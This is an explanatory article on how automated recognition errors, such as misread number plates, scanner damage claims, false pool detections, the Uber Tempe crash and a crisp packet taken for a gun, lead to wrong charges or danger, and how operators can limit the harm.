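# When automated recognition gets it wrong: financial and safety consequences, and how operators can limit the damage

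## How a wrong label becomes a wrong charge or a dangerous act

A recognition system is software that turns an image into a label, such as a plate number, an amount of money, a product or a person's identity. Toll roads use these systems to bill drivers who pass without stopping, banks use them to credit cheques, and shops use them to price goods at the till. Carmakers build them into vehicles that steer and brake automatically. Many recognition systems use optical character recognition (OCR), software that reads printed or handwritten text from an image. A plate reader is a camera with OCR that reads vehicle number plates. The operator is the organisation that runs the system and acts on its labels, and is often separate from the vendor that built the software.

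A misclassification is a label that differs from what the image shows. When the label is text or a number, the error is usually called a misreading. A misreading does no harm until the operator acts on it, for example by billing turnpike drivers for trips they did not make. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Zero problem* (2026) links such bills to a change in Pennsylvania's new plates.

### From image to label and confidence score

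Most current systems contain a neural network, a program that takes its internal settings from training on labelled examples instead of from hand-written rules. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, describe the usual last step. For each label *k* that it has available, the network computes a raw score *z*ₖ, known as a logit. A formula called the softmax then converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

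*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The system outputs the label with the largest *p*, and that *p* is the confidence score. Suppose a network has only three labels, with logits of 4.0 for ordinary apples, 1.5 for organic apples and 0.5 for pears. The formula gives 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, so the output is "ordinary apples, 0.90". Because the numbers must add up to one, the network would also label a photograph of a quince as one of these three products, possibly with a high score.

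Vendors usually present the score as a probability. Microsoft's *Interpret and improve accuracy and confidence scores*, a guide to its document-reading service, explains that a value of 0.95 means the prediction is likely correct 19 times out of 20. That is true only if the system is well calibrated. In a perfectly calibrated system, the share of correct labels at every confidence level equals that confidence, so 80 of 100 labels scored at 0.8 are right. The softmax formula doesn't guarantee this. Guo and colleagues compared an older 5-layer network with a newer 110-layer one on the same photographs. The older network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The newer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was substantially higher than its accuracy. Part of their explanation is that once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training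 can still improve the measure it optimizes by raising confidence.

Overconfidence varies between neural networks. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some newer model families are both highly accurate and well calibrated, so an operator has to measure calibration for the system it runs, on the images it actually receives.

A poor image can make a model less accurate without lowering its confidence. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tested two small vision-language models, which take an image and a question and produce an answer in words. The models had to pick the right name for a dish from four options, with 100 food photographs in each condition. When the photographs were severely darkened, one model's accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.22, slightly below the 0.25 expected from guessing, but the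 confidence it stated in its answers stayed at about 0.87. The model's internal probabilities were a much better guide in most other conditions, but they also barely changed when the photographs were darkened. This is a single-author preprint on two small models and one dataset, so the exact figures will not carry over to a toll camera. Ferdous's advice to check the quality of an image before the model processes it probably does carry over, because a confidence score afterwards may not reveal the problem. Having the same model check its answer may not help either. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that such models can repeatedly recheck their own work, arrive at a wrong answer and still give a high confidence figure.

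### Thresholds, false positives and false negatives

The threshold is the confidence score above which the system acts without human review. The Colorado toll road E-470 uses a threshold of 94%, according to KOAA's *Colorado driver warns others after getting a wrong E470 toll bill*. The system sends readings at or above 94% to the state's vehicle agency for the owner's address and the rest to a human reviewer.

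Setting a threshold involves a tradeoff between false positives, which report something that is not there, and false negatives, which miss something that is. Google's teaching page *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* uses a spam filter as an example. If two emails score 0.99 and 0.51, a threshold of 0.5 sends both to the spam folder, while a threshold of 0.95 sends only the first. The higher threshold puts fewer legitimate emails in the spam folder (false positives) but lets more spam into the inbox (false negatives). The page warns against using 0.5 as a default when one kind of error does more harm than the other, or when the thing being detected is rare.

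A single misreading of a plate or product is often both kinds of error at once. If a plate reader takes a B for an 8 and the resulting number belongs to someone else, that person is billed for a trip they did not make, and the driver who made it is not billed. An operator that counts only complaints will hear about the wrong bill but not the missing one.

It may not hear about the first half either. A silent error is a wrong label that nobody notices, so it appears in no complaint or error count. Steed Dolan, the driver in KOAA's story, almost paid his wrong bill before he called the toll road, and he worried about the people who never realise. *What To Do When A Toll Camera Sends You A Wrongful Charge* (Clougher, 2026) advises drivers to contact the tollway directly as soon as possible, which is sound advice but helps only drivers who have spotted the charge.

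### The chain from image to correction

The process has five stages: the image, the label, the operating rule, the action and the correction. The operating rule is the operator's decision about what should follow from a label, including the threshold for acting on it. An error does damage only if it gets through the first four stages. The correction determines how long the damage lasts and how much of it the operator can undo.

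In a hypothetical shop, a camera at the self-checkout identifies loose fruit. Organic apples cost $3 a pound, and ordinary apples of the same variety cost $2. A shopper puts down a three-pound bag of organic apples. The camera labels them as ordinary apples, so the till charges $6 instead of $9.

The error starts in the image, where glare from the ceiling light on the bag hides the small stickers that mark the fruit as organic. Without the stickers, organic and non-organic fruit look the same, so the photograph can't show which kind is in the bag. A better-placed lamp would have prevented the error, as would a check that rejects images with glare and prompts the shopper to turn the bag.

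The network labels this image "ordinary apples" with a confidence of 0.90. Further training on the same list of labels would not have helped, because the image does not show the stickers. The vendor could instead have added a label for "apples, type not visible" and trained the network to use it.

The shop charges for any label that scores above 0.85. A threshold of 0.95 would have sent this bag to an attendant, along with many bags that the camera had labelled correctly. The shop could have caught this bag with less staff time by calling an attendant whenever the two most likely labels have different prices and the second scores above, say, 0.05. Here the second label, organic apples, scored 0.07.

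The next step is the action, a charge of $6. An independent check, meaning a second source of evidence that does not fail for the same reasons as the first, could still have prevented it. For example, the till's ordinary scanner could read a barcode on the bag, which does not depend on the camera's view of the stickers. The scale under the fruit is also a separate instrument, but it would not help because three pounds of organic apples weigh the same as three pounds of ordinary ones.

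The receipt lists ordinary apples, but the shopper has saved $3 and so has a reason not to mention it. The shop doesn't discover the error until the weekly stock count shows fewer organic apples on the shelf than the sales records imply. It can then change its rule, but it is unlikely to recover the $3. If ordinary apples had been labeled as organic instead, the shopper would have overpaid by $3, and the shop could have refunded the card if anyone had noticed.

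The stock count also limits the loss. If the shop sells at most 40 such bags a day and counts once a week, the error can cost it at most 7 × 40 × $3, or $840, before someone sees the gap. That figure is the shop's exposure, or the most money or harm that wrong labels can cause before someone notices and stops them. A daily count would reduce it to $120 without improving the camera.

The same links can lead to physical harm. Suppose a car's camera system fails to detect a pedestrian. The label is "clear road", the operating rule is to keep going, and the car does not slow down. Guo and colleagues use a similar case to argue for accurate confidence scores: when the network's confidence about whether there is an obstacle is low, the car should rely more on its other sensors for braking. False positives can also hurt people, since a car that brakes hard for a nonexistent obstacle may be hit from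 behind. The main difference from billing is in the last link, correction. An operator can refund a toll, but correcting an error after an injury mostly protects the next person, so the earlier links have to stop more of the errors.

### Accidents and attacks

The glare in the apple example was accidental and would have affected only some bags. An operator can estimate how often such errors occur from past data. If staff check 10,000 randomly chosen bags and find 20 wrong labels, the error rate is about 0.2%, give or take roughly 0.1 percentage points for chance. Over a million bags, the shop should expect about 2,000 errors.

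The estimate holds only while conditions stay the same. Dirt and glare change with the season, and a state may redesign its plates, as Pennsylvania did. These changes can raise the error rate sharply, but they aren't deliberate attempts to exploit the operator's weakest point.

An adversarial input is an image or object that someone has deliberately altered so that a recognition system mislabels it. For example, a shopper might alter the look of the fruit until the camera reliably takes it for something cheaper. The error rate on that shopper's bags is then close to 100%, and the 0.2% rate from the random sample doesn't apply to them. The person who alters the input also chooses the direction and size of the error. Accidental misreadings of cheques may credit too much or too little, but someone who alters a cheque to deceive the reader will make it credit too much, by enough to be worth stealing.

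Computer security researchers have long drawn this distinction between random faults and deliberate attacks. Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer* describes cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages by which computers identify users and authenticate transactions. A protocol may consist of only two to five messages, yet people kept finding flaws in well-known ones years after publication, because a hostile opponent could alter the messages at will. Schneier, in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, contrasts this with "Murphy's computer", which has to keep working despite random faults. Against an intelligent adversary, he writes, a computer has to work while someone tries to make it fail in the worst way at the worst time, "again and again".

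An operator's exposure depends most on whether an error repeats. A chance reflection seldom recurs in exactly the same form, but an alteration that has worked once can work every day until someone notices. Accidental errors and deliberate exploitation can also overlap. A shopper who notices that the till undercharges for organic apples and comes back every week for more has altered nothing, but is deliberately exploiting the error.

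Past fraud gives an operator some idea of what to expect, but the figures go out of date when attackers learn a new method or find a more profitable target. This is why NIST (2025), the US standards institute, organizes its terminology for attacks on machine learning partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An error rate measured on ordinary traffic doesn't include any of this information.

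### Billing faults that are not recognition errors

A toll bill can be wrong even when no camera has misread a plate. This happened on a large scale in Illinois in the summer of 2026, when old charges began to appear on thousands of I-PASS accounts, which the Illinois Tollway uses to bill most regular customers. Misread plates would have been a reasonable guess, because the Tollway also charges video tolls. The Maryland Transportation Authority's *Video Tolling* defines this method as using still images of a number plate to identify the vehicle that owes the toll.

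CBS News Chicago's *Mysterious charges for thousands of Illinois Tollway drivers caused by extra digit*, published in August, draws on internal emails obtained through a freedom-of-information request. From the previous November, the Tollway's computers had been receiving four-digit codes, but the system could handle only three digits. According to one email, the error was connected with the agency's switch from plastic transponders to sticker tags. Large numbers of transactions failed and a backlog built up. Staff tried to process transactions by hand, but this repeatedly failed, and the system added late-payment surcharges that customers did not owe. An estimated 860,000 transactions had wrong surcharges, according to the emails.

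The number of people affected is less clear. A spokesperson first said 100,000 accounts, the documents listed more than 200,000, and the Tollway later put the figure at about 170,000 of its 5.8 million customers. In that later statement, the Tollway blamed "multifaceted technological enhancements", one of which had introduced new business rules, and said certain video tolls had not posted to accounts. Another rule prolonged the delay. The Tollway sends no invoice until a customer has missed at least three tolls, so a customer might not learn of a January toll until November. The agency said it had since corrected the logic and that no customer would pay more than the lowest I-PASS rate.

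In terms of the five links, the fault came after the label. A reviewer could have checked every plate image and agreed with every reading, and the surcharges would still have gone out. A higher confidence threshold would not have stopped them either. A daily count of failed transactions might well have exposed the problem early, because the count jumps when a system suddenly rejects a whole class of codes.

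Correction, however, failed in the same way as it does after a misreading. CBS News Chicago's *I-PASS glitch cautions subscribers about unpaid tolls. Some nearly a year ago* reports that one of the station's producers found out only because he opened the Tollway's app to add a credit card. The agency had not notified affected customers, and advised people to check their accounts regularly. Customers also could not work out the cause themselves. In CBS News Chicago's *Illinois tollway drivers vent frustration after glitch leaves 100,000 with unexpected warnings*, a driver describes five unpaid tolls from a year earlier that had suddenly appeared on her account. The Tollway told her that the glitch had not affected her, but gave her no clear answer about what had.

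Some wrong charges can be blamed on either the label or the owner lookup. NBC Chicago reported on 110 I-PASS customers whom other states had charged thousands of dollars for trips they never took. The machines in those states read the plate numbers but could not tell plate types apart, and in Illinois a passenger car and a truck can carry the same number on different types of plate. If the label only had to give the number, it was correct and the mistake was looking up an owner with too little information, but if it had to identify the vehicle, it was incomplete. An operator could fix this by training the system to read the plate type or by not billing automatically when a number matches more than one vehicle.

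## Documented cases in which a misreading moved money

A misreading can send a bill to the wrong person or make the amount wrong. Plate readers' errors mostly send the bill to the wrong person, because the plate number identifies the payer. Rental companies that scan returned cars for dents and tax offices that look for swimming pools in aerial photographs already know whom to bill, so their errors change how much that person owes.

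### Pennsylvania's slashed zero

Pennsylvania's wrong toll bills stem from a license plate change meant to prevent an earlier error. In 2020 a parking officer entered the letter O instead of a zero for a personalized plate, and a car on Pittsburgh's North Side was wrongly clamped for unpaid tickets. The driver suggested making the two characters easier to tell apart. According to WPXI's *Pennsylvania has a problem with license plates, and it could cost drivers*, state officials adopted the idea and put a slash through the zero.

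Pennsylvania's new Liberty Bell plate came out in spring 2025, according to New Jersey 101.5's *Pennsylvania's new license plate is tripping up E-ZPass*. Plate readers then began to mistake its slashed zero for an 8. Jalopnik's *Pennsylvania's License Plate Readers Can't Tell The Difference* attributes this to the slash, which crosses only the centre of the digit instead of running diagonally across all of it. At highway speed and low resolution, the zero looks much like an 8.

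PennDOT, the state's transportation department, says it designed the plate in consultation with the state police and the Pennsylvania Turnpike, and that the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators recommends a slashed zero. Jalopnik found no specific mention of the slashed zero on the association's website. It did find a standard that requires lookalikes such as 8 and B, or O, Q and 0, to be easy to distinguish and advises states to consult toll authorities about characters that are hard to read. Driving a few sample plates past the Turnpike's cameras would have been a stronger check than consultation, and might have exposed the problem before the plate went into general use.

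The Turnpike's Toll By Plate system sends an invoice to the owner of the plate number that the camera reads, so a misreading can charge the wrong driver. In the case that brought the fault to WPXI's attention in February 2026, an invoice listed a plate ending in 88 when the actual plate ended in 08. The Turnpike dismissed that invoice immediately. Kent's *Drivers receiving wrong toll bills due to new Pennsylvania plate design* (2026) reported that "a handful" of motorists had received wrong bills. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New 250th anniversary license plate design leaves some drivers with tolls* (2026), the Turnpike's press secretary said there had been no significant complaints but could not say when the agency would fix the problem.

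WPXI's *Local man says he got a PA Turnpike bill* (2026) describes a $40 invoice sent to Matt Weaver for travel in the eastern part of the state, where he says he has never been. His plate ends in an 8, but the plate in the photo ended in a zero and was on a different car. Weaver noticed both differences himself, called the Turnpike and got the matter resolved. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette was still reporting wrong bills on 7 October.

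The agencies have said since February that the readers will improve. PennDOT expected this to happen as more of the new plates passed through the system, and the Turnpike's press secretary said in CBS News' *Did the Pa. Turnpike send you a bill* that "it takes time to learn". If the readers use neural networks, however, more traffic helps only if someone finds the misread plates, supplies the correct numbers and retrains the software. A network trained on its own uncorrected readings could assign more confidence to misreading a slashed zero as an 8.

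The Turnpike was doing some of this work. It said in February that its software vendor was looking at the problem, and in October that "a couple of software enhancements" had not completely eliminated it. The Pittsburgh Parking Authority fixed a similar problem with a software upgrade, so a fix is possible, although plates may be easier to read with parking cameras than with turnpike cameras. The new plates with slashed zeros are becoming more common, so the number of wrong bills will rise if the error rate stays the same.

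Turnpike officials also advised drivers to get an E-ZPass, a transponder that identifies the car by a signal instead of a photograph. This helps a driver whose zero the camera would misread, but it does much less for someone like Weaver, who was billed for another car's trip, because a transponder in his car can't identify the other one.

### Seven notices for a driver in Los Angeles

The Pennsylvania fault affected a whole plate design, but in California the similarity between just two plates led to seven wrong notices. ABC7 San Francisco's *'I haven't driven in SF in 20 years!'* (2026) describes the case of Jilian Parker, who has lived in Los Angeles for 40 years. In April and May 2026 she received seven toll violations from the I-580 Express Lanes in Alameda County, in Northern California, totaling $73.50, or an average of $10.50 each.

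Parker found the cause in the photograph on the notice, which showed a plate with a Q where hers has an O. She called the violation processing department, which said it would flag the system so that she received no more notices. She heard this promise three times, but five more notices followed the first two. On a later call, an employee told her there was nothing they could do and that she should probably change her plate. Parker has a digital plate, which is more expensive to change.

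The problem was hard to fix partly because several organisations shared the work. A contractor runs the plate readers for the Alameda County Transportation Commission, and the Bay Area Toll Authority manages FasTrak, which sends the notices. Cancelling a notice at FasTrak does not change what the contractor's camera will read next time. To protect Parker, someone had to stop that reading from becoming a bill, for instance by holding every trip under her plate number until a person had checked the picture.

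The commission said its systems don't use artificial intelligence, but its explanation fits the pattern of overconfident software. It admitted that the system had "consistently interpreted a license plate incorrectly while also assigning a high level of confidence". The county agency told the station that it reduces errors by not processing transactions below a certain threshold and by requiring review when one trip produces several plate numbers. The threshold would not have caught Parker's case, and the review rule would not have caught it either if every camera read the Q as an O.

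The commission also said that its system must achieve 99.5% accuracy on image-based toll transactions, which allows up to 5,000 errors per million. This requirement is an average over all cars, so the system could meet it while mistaking one commuter's plate for another person's similar plate on every trip.

FasTrak eventually recognised the error and helped resolve it. The agency calls such cases rare. The previous year, drivers filed more than 72,000 disputes, equal to about 0.3% of the nearly 24 million toll invoices. That figure leaves out errors that no one reported and includes disputes over correct bills, so it isn't an error rate. The station also found no clear instructions on FasTrak's main page for reporting mistaken identity, although each notice had a link for disputing the charge. The commission expects to finish upgrading its ageing equipment and software by winter.

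### Another car's stolen petrol

By December 2024, BP had sent Buddhika Rajapakse of Auckland two letters asking him to pay for fuel taken from a petrol station in Whanganui, a town he had not been driving in. RNZ's *BP pursues Auckland man for petrol theft* (2024) reports that his plate is EDR165, while the one in the photograph appeared to be EDR166. He drives a white sedan, but the photograph showed a black station wagon.

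BP's rule was evidently to match the plate number and send the letter. According to Rajapakse, nobody compared the photograph with the make, model and colour of the registered vehicle. That simple, independent check would have prevented both letters even if the software had kept misreading the plate.

There may also have been deliberate deception. Rajapakse said BP had told him that its high-resolution photographs showed the plate EDR156, with the 5 doctored into a 6. If so, the altered plate would read EDR166, and a correct reading would have led BP to the owner of that number, not to Rajapakse. On these numbers, there was still a misreading or a clerical mistake somewhere. A thief with a false plate does not need the software to misread it, because a correct reading still sends the bill to someone else. In that case too, the black station wagon would have revealed the error.

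BP lost the fuel and asked the wrong man, Rajapakse, to pay for it. He had to ring a contact centre and explain that his plates were in Auckland. BP believed him and told him it had reported the case to the police. He knew of no change to the process, so he expected more letters if the thief came back.

### A short stop recorded as a day's parking

A plate reader can also cause the right driver to be charged too much. In Christchurch, parents who used The Landing car park to drop off and pick up children at a childcare centre received fines for parking all day, allegedly because the system had treated several short visits as one long one. The AI Incident Database's *Alleged License Plate Recognition Errors in Christchurch Lead to Wrongful Parking Fines* dates the problem to about October 2024 and says that it affected dozens of parents.

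Missed readings alone can cause this. Suppose a parent arrives at 8:00, leaves at 8:10, returns at 16:50 and leaves again at 17:00. If the camera misses the plate at 8:10 and 16:50, the system records only the arrival at 8:00 and the departure at 17:00. Both times are correct, but the record shows nine hours of parking instead of 20 minutes. It is uncertain whether exactly this happened in Christchurch, but the example shows why an operator should count missing readings as well as wrong ones. The car park's operator acknowledged that there might be errors and continued to enforce the fines.

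### Rental-car scanners: finding damage and pricing it

Hertz began installing automated damage scanners at US airports in autumn 2024. The scanners photograph returned cars to detect dents and scuffs, and Hertz charges renters for the damage found. In April 2025, Hertz announced a partnership with UVeye, an Israeli company that makes such scanners. A letter from US senator Blumenthal (2025) to Hertz's chief executive said that by that August the company had scanners at six or more airports and reportedly planned to reach 100 locations by the end of the year.

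The charge that drew the most attention was $440 for a scuff about an inch long on a Volkswagen's rear wheel in Atlanta. CBT News breaks it down into $250 for the repair, $125 for processing and $65 for administration. Fees made up $190, or 43%, of the total, and Wilkins gives the same figure in *Hertz Deploys AI Scanner That's Charging Hundreds of Dollars for Tiny Scratches*. The dispute was about the price. The scanner had correctly detected a real scuff, so better recognition would not have reduced the bill.

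A $195 charge in Blumenthal's letter is harder to classify. A renter and a Hertz employee had both checked the car and found no damage, but the scanner reported a dent. The repair cost $80, and Hertz added $115 in fees for detecting and estimating the damage and for processing the claim. The scanner may have found a shallow dent that both people missed, or reported one that did not exist. UVeye reportedly advertises that its technology finds five times as much damage as manual checks. If so, scanners will often find real damage that employees miss, so an employee's failure to see a dent does not prove a false detection. To check, someone would have to inspect the panel again under good light before the next renter drove off.

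In his letter to Hertz, Blumenthal writes of "seemingly insignificant or even nonexistent damage claims", but none of the cases he details is a confirmed false detection. He asked Hertz for figures that would help distinguish claims for minor damage from claims for nonexistent damage, including the accuracy of its scanners and employees and the number of claims for damage that an employee had not seen. He also asked for the lowest accuracy Hertz had been willing to accept when it chose UVeye. He asked for a response by 16 September 2025.

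Hertz also offered discounts for fast payment, which would have reduced the $195 charge to $130 if the renter paid within one day. Suppose a renter who disputes the charge pays nothing if the dispute succeeds and the full $195 if it fails. The expected cost of a dispute is then less than $130 only if the chance of success is greater than one third. A renter who thinks the chance is 30% can expect to save money by paying at once, even if the dent never existed and even before counting the time a dispute takes.

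The appeals process made it even harder to dispute a charge. Renters first had to deal with a chatbot that could only flag a case for later review by a person. The renter with the $440 charge sent an email instead and was told he would get an answer within ten business days, but his discount expired after seven days. A company that paused the discount deadline while it considered an objection would get a more reliable idea of how many renters actually accept its charges.

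The OECD's *Hertz's AI Damage Scanner Triggers Controversy Over Excessive Customer Charges* collects press reports with AI-generated summaries, which give Hertz's position second hand. One summary says that the company manually reviewed the damage in the $440 case, and another says that it considers the system more transparent and fair. A manual review can confirm that a scuff exists, but the renter's complaint was about the amount charged. The OECD is also inconsistent about whether the charge alone makes the case an AI incident. It classifies some articles about the case as incident reports because the customer suffered financial harm, and others as background because nothing suggests that the scanner malfunctioned.

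In April 2026, the congressional candidate Jack Schlossberg renewed public pressure by urging the Federal Trade Commission to examine whether the charges were an unfair practice. The Dallas Express' *JFK's Grandson Takes On Hertz's AI* reports that the commission said it does not respond to political demands. Auto Rental News reports that the commission also said it does not disclose whether an investigation exists. Neither a senator's questions nor Schlossberg's demand is a regulatory finding against Hertz.

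### Swimming pools in French aerial photographs

In France, owners pay more property tax if they have a permanent swimming pool. In autumn 2021 the tax authority, DGFiP, began a trial in nine departments of Foncier innovant (roughly "innovative land tax"), a programme to find undeclared pools. According to DGFiP's *L'intelligence artificielle au service de la lutte contre la fraude*, published in August 2022, software extracts the outlines of pools and buildings from public aerial photographs, and a second program compares them with tax and planning records. An official then checks every apparent discrepancy, and the authority writes to ask the owner to declare the pool before it charges any tax.

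The trial found 20,356 taxable pools. They brought in about €4.1 million for 2022 and €5.7 million in back taxes for earlier years, an average of roughly €480 a pool. More than 94% of owners confirmed that their pool was taxable. Owners received letters only after an official had removed the detections that looked wrong, so this figure measures the software and the official together. The 2022 results do not include the share of detections that officials rejected, so they provide no error rate for the software alone.

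A later report for the finance committee of the National Assembly, *Dysfonctionnements dans la gestion des impôts locaux et leurs conséquences* (Pirès Beaune and Amiel, 2025), found that more than 60% of automatic detections were false positives. By then the programme also looked for undeclared or wrongly taxed buildings in about thirty departments, so this rate does not apply to pools alone.

The 60% and the 94% are compatible because the first describes the software's flags and the second describes the cases that remain after officials check them. Suppose the software flags 1,000 properties and 600 of the flags are wrong. If officials reject 575 of these and keep all 400 real cases, the authority writes to 425 owners, of whom 400, or 94%, owe tax. Without the check, it would have written to 600 owners with nothing to declare, instead of 25. The software is a poor basis for deciding who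 should pay, but it helps officials choose which properties to check, which is how the French rule uses it.

The two deputies judged the programme positively overall and described its results as satisfactory but modest. It had cost €35.17 million in total, compared with DGFiP's original estimate of €24 million for 2021 to 2023. The deputies expected about €40 million in additional revenue in 2024, and DGFiP reported in a presentation that it had detected 122,500 pools that it would tax from that year. The deputies concluded that the technology should support officials and make their work easier. DGFiP has continued to extend the programme, and building detection should cover all of mainland France by 2026.

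France's national audit court also objected that the programme left out Corsica and the overseas departments, so two owners with identical undeclared pools faced different odds of detection, according to The Connexion's *France's way of tracking undeclared pools is unfair, says report*. The deputies' later report lists both areas as covered. A false positive rate does not measure this unfairness, because the owners who benefit are never detected.

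Even when software detects taxable property correctly, DGFiP relies on the property register to identify who should pay. Pirès Beaune and Amiel report that delays in updating the register caused DGFiP to send property tax notices to the wrong households, which led to an average of €481 million a year in cancelled tax between 2017 and 2024. These errors had nothing to do with image recognition, but the cancelled tax was much larger than the entire revenue from detected pools.

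### Small sums and the burden of proof

Outside France, most of these charges are small enough that a person might reasonably pay one to be rid of it. If resolving one of Parker's $10.50 notices by phone takes half an hour, paying is cheaper for anyone who values their time at more than $21 an hour. The total can still be considerable. If, hypothetically, one in a thousand of FasTrak's nearly 24 million yearly invoices went to the wrong person, at an average of $10.50 each, the wrong charges would total about $250,000 a year. An agency could truthfully describe errors at that rate as rare.

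The person charged also has to find the evidence that the charge is wrong. Weaver and Parker compared the plates in the photographs with their own, and Rajapakse had to explain where his car was. Each operator already had the photograph, and in two of the three cases, comparing it with the registered owner's vehicle details would have shown a plainly different car. In Parker's case, the operator only needed to look more closely at one letter.

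Proving that something did not happen is harder. A parent in Christchurch has to show that the car left the car park at 8:10, when the dispute may exist only because that departure wasn't recorded. A Hertz renter who has already returned the car has to show that a door had no dent, and will probably lose without photographs from that day. The company can inspect the door at any time until it repairs the car or rents it out again.

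In the French programme, the operator does more of this work. An official checks the photograph before anyone contacts the owner, and the owner can respond before the tax is due. Most false detections therefore take up the tax authority's staff time without costing owners any money, which gives the authority a reason to reduce them.

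## Documented cases in which a misreading endangered people

A wrong label can lead a car to keep driving, police officers to draw their guns or a judge to sign an arrest warrant. The harm depends on how soon the action follows and on whether anyone who notices the error can still stop the action.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system, and an Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on its investigation, uses the car's recorded data to reconstruct the last ten seconds before the crash.

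The system detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", meaning unknown. It predicted each object's path from its tracking history, which listed the positions where the system had already detected it, and from a goal that depended on its label. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, the goal was normally to continue along that lane. The system assigned no goal to an object labelled "other", so it treated the object as stationary.

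Whenever the label changed, the system stopped using the tracking history and handled the object as if it had just appeared. The woman's label changed many times in less than five seconds:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and along the next lane |
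| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

She was walking from the left towards the car's lane, and a continuous record of her positions would have shown this, but the system erased the record each time it changed her label. When a label lasted long enough for a new record to begin, the goal the system assigned to a vehicle or bicycle still led it to predict that she would move along the road instead of across it. The system never labelled her a pedestrian, and even that label would have helped only if it had lasted. The system had no goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk, so it had to track a person's movement under an unchanging "pedestrian" label to predict that they would cross.

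With 1.5 seconds left, the system planned to steer around a stationary object. At 1.2 seconds it placed the woman fully in the car's path and could no longer steer around her. Avoiding her required harder braking than Uber's limits allowed. Uber had designed the system to hold back the brakes for one second in such an emergency, so that it could verify the hazard or the employee could take over. The system did not warn the employee when that second began.

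Uber had added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for a hazard that did not exist. In 25 of the test fleet's 37 earlier crashes and incidents, another vehicle had hit the Uber car from behind, although the NTSB does not attribute these collisions to false alarms. In Tempe the delay used up one of the remaining 1.2 seconds, while the car travelled about 60 feet. Uber had also designed the system not to brake hard when that would soften a collision but not prevent it. When the delay ended, the system therefore sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

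Removing the delay alone would probably not have saved her. The system could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, but it could increase its braking by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so it needed 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach full braking and had only 1.2. It had already lost the 4.4 seconds between the first detection and the emergency because the labels kept changing.

The employee was streaming a video on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the impact. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. Among the contributing factors, it cited Uber's inadequate risk assessment and weak supervision of its test drivers, the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight. An attentive driver could have seen the pedestrian as the car left a bend 3.9 seconds before the impact, and could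 have stopped in time by braking fully within the next 1.9 seconds. But Uber's emergency plan relied on a person whose attention was likely to drift on a route the fleet had driven about 50,000 times.

Uber had also disabled the Volvo's built-in automatic emergency brakes while its own system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. In the simulations, its brakes avoided a collision in 17 cases and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors. However, Thatcham Research in Britain recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the same model either missed the dummy or slowed down significantly before hitting it.

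After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed. It also removed the one-second delay and left Volvo's automatic braking on. In Uber's own simulation, the revised system started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber reported no increase in false alarms without the delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45 mph, so the result might have been different at the old speed.

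Driverless cars in commercial service have also had problems with obstacles, as Uber's prototype did. In May 2025 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, recalled the software on 1,212 cars because it could let them hit chains, gates and similar barriers. A chain across a driveway does not move, so the car does not have to predict its path, only detect it and treat it as something it cannot drive through. Chains and gates are ordinary objects, unlike the doctored road signs that researchers have used to fool cameras.

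### A crisp packet at Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, police handcuffed and searched Taki Allen, a student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, because a camera system had misidentified his crisp packet as a gun. In an interview that CNN quotes, he said officers had pointed a gun at him and he had wondered whether he was about to die. He had been holding the packet with "two hands and one finger out".

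Baltimore County Public Schools uses Omnilert software to look for guns in images from more than 7,000 cameras. The district's *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) describes how an alert should work. Trained safety staff review it immediately, validate or cancel it, and notify the police only if they validate it. Other administrators receive the alerts and cancellations only for information.

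Omnilert's monitoring team looked at the image and saw "what appeared to be a firearm", according to The Baltimore Banner. The district received the alert at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, two school safety managers and a county police employee who worked with the schools had looked at the image, disagreed, and cancelled the alert.

The principal, Kate Smith, had received the alert but did not know it had been cancelled. At 7:17, eleven minutes after the reviewers had finished, she reported it to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". By then, a label that three people had rejected had become a report of an armed person, and the patrol officers had no obvious reason to suspect that it came from a camera.

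Omnilert called the alert a "false positive" but said the system responded as designed, according to Government Technology. The district's superintendent also said the program "did what it was supposed to do", because it had sent the alert to people who could verify it. In a statement reported in Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School*, Omnilert's spokesperson blamed the lighting, the colours of the packet and the way Allen held it. Allen said an officer showed him the picture and that it looked like a bag of chips to him.

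The superintendent's defence is reasonable for the software, since a system that flags possible guns for review will flag some things that aren't guns. It is weaker for the arrangement as a whole, because the district sent unreviewed alerts to principals, who could then contact the police without going through the reviewers. A cancellation could prevent that only if the principal read it.

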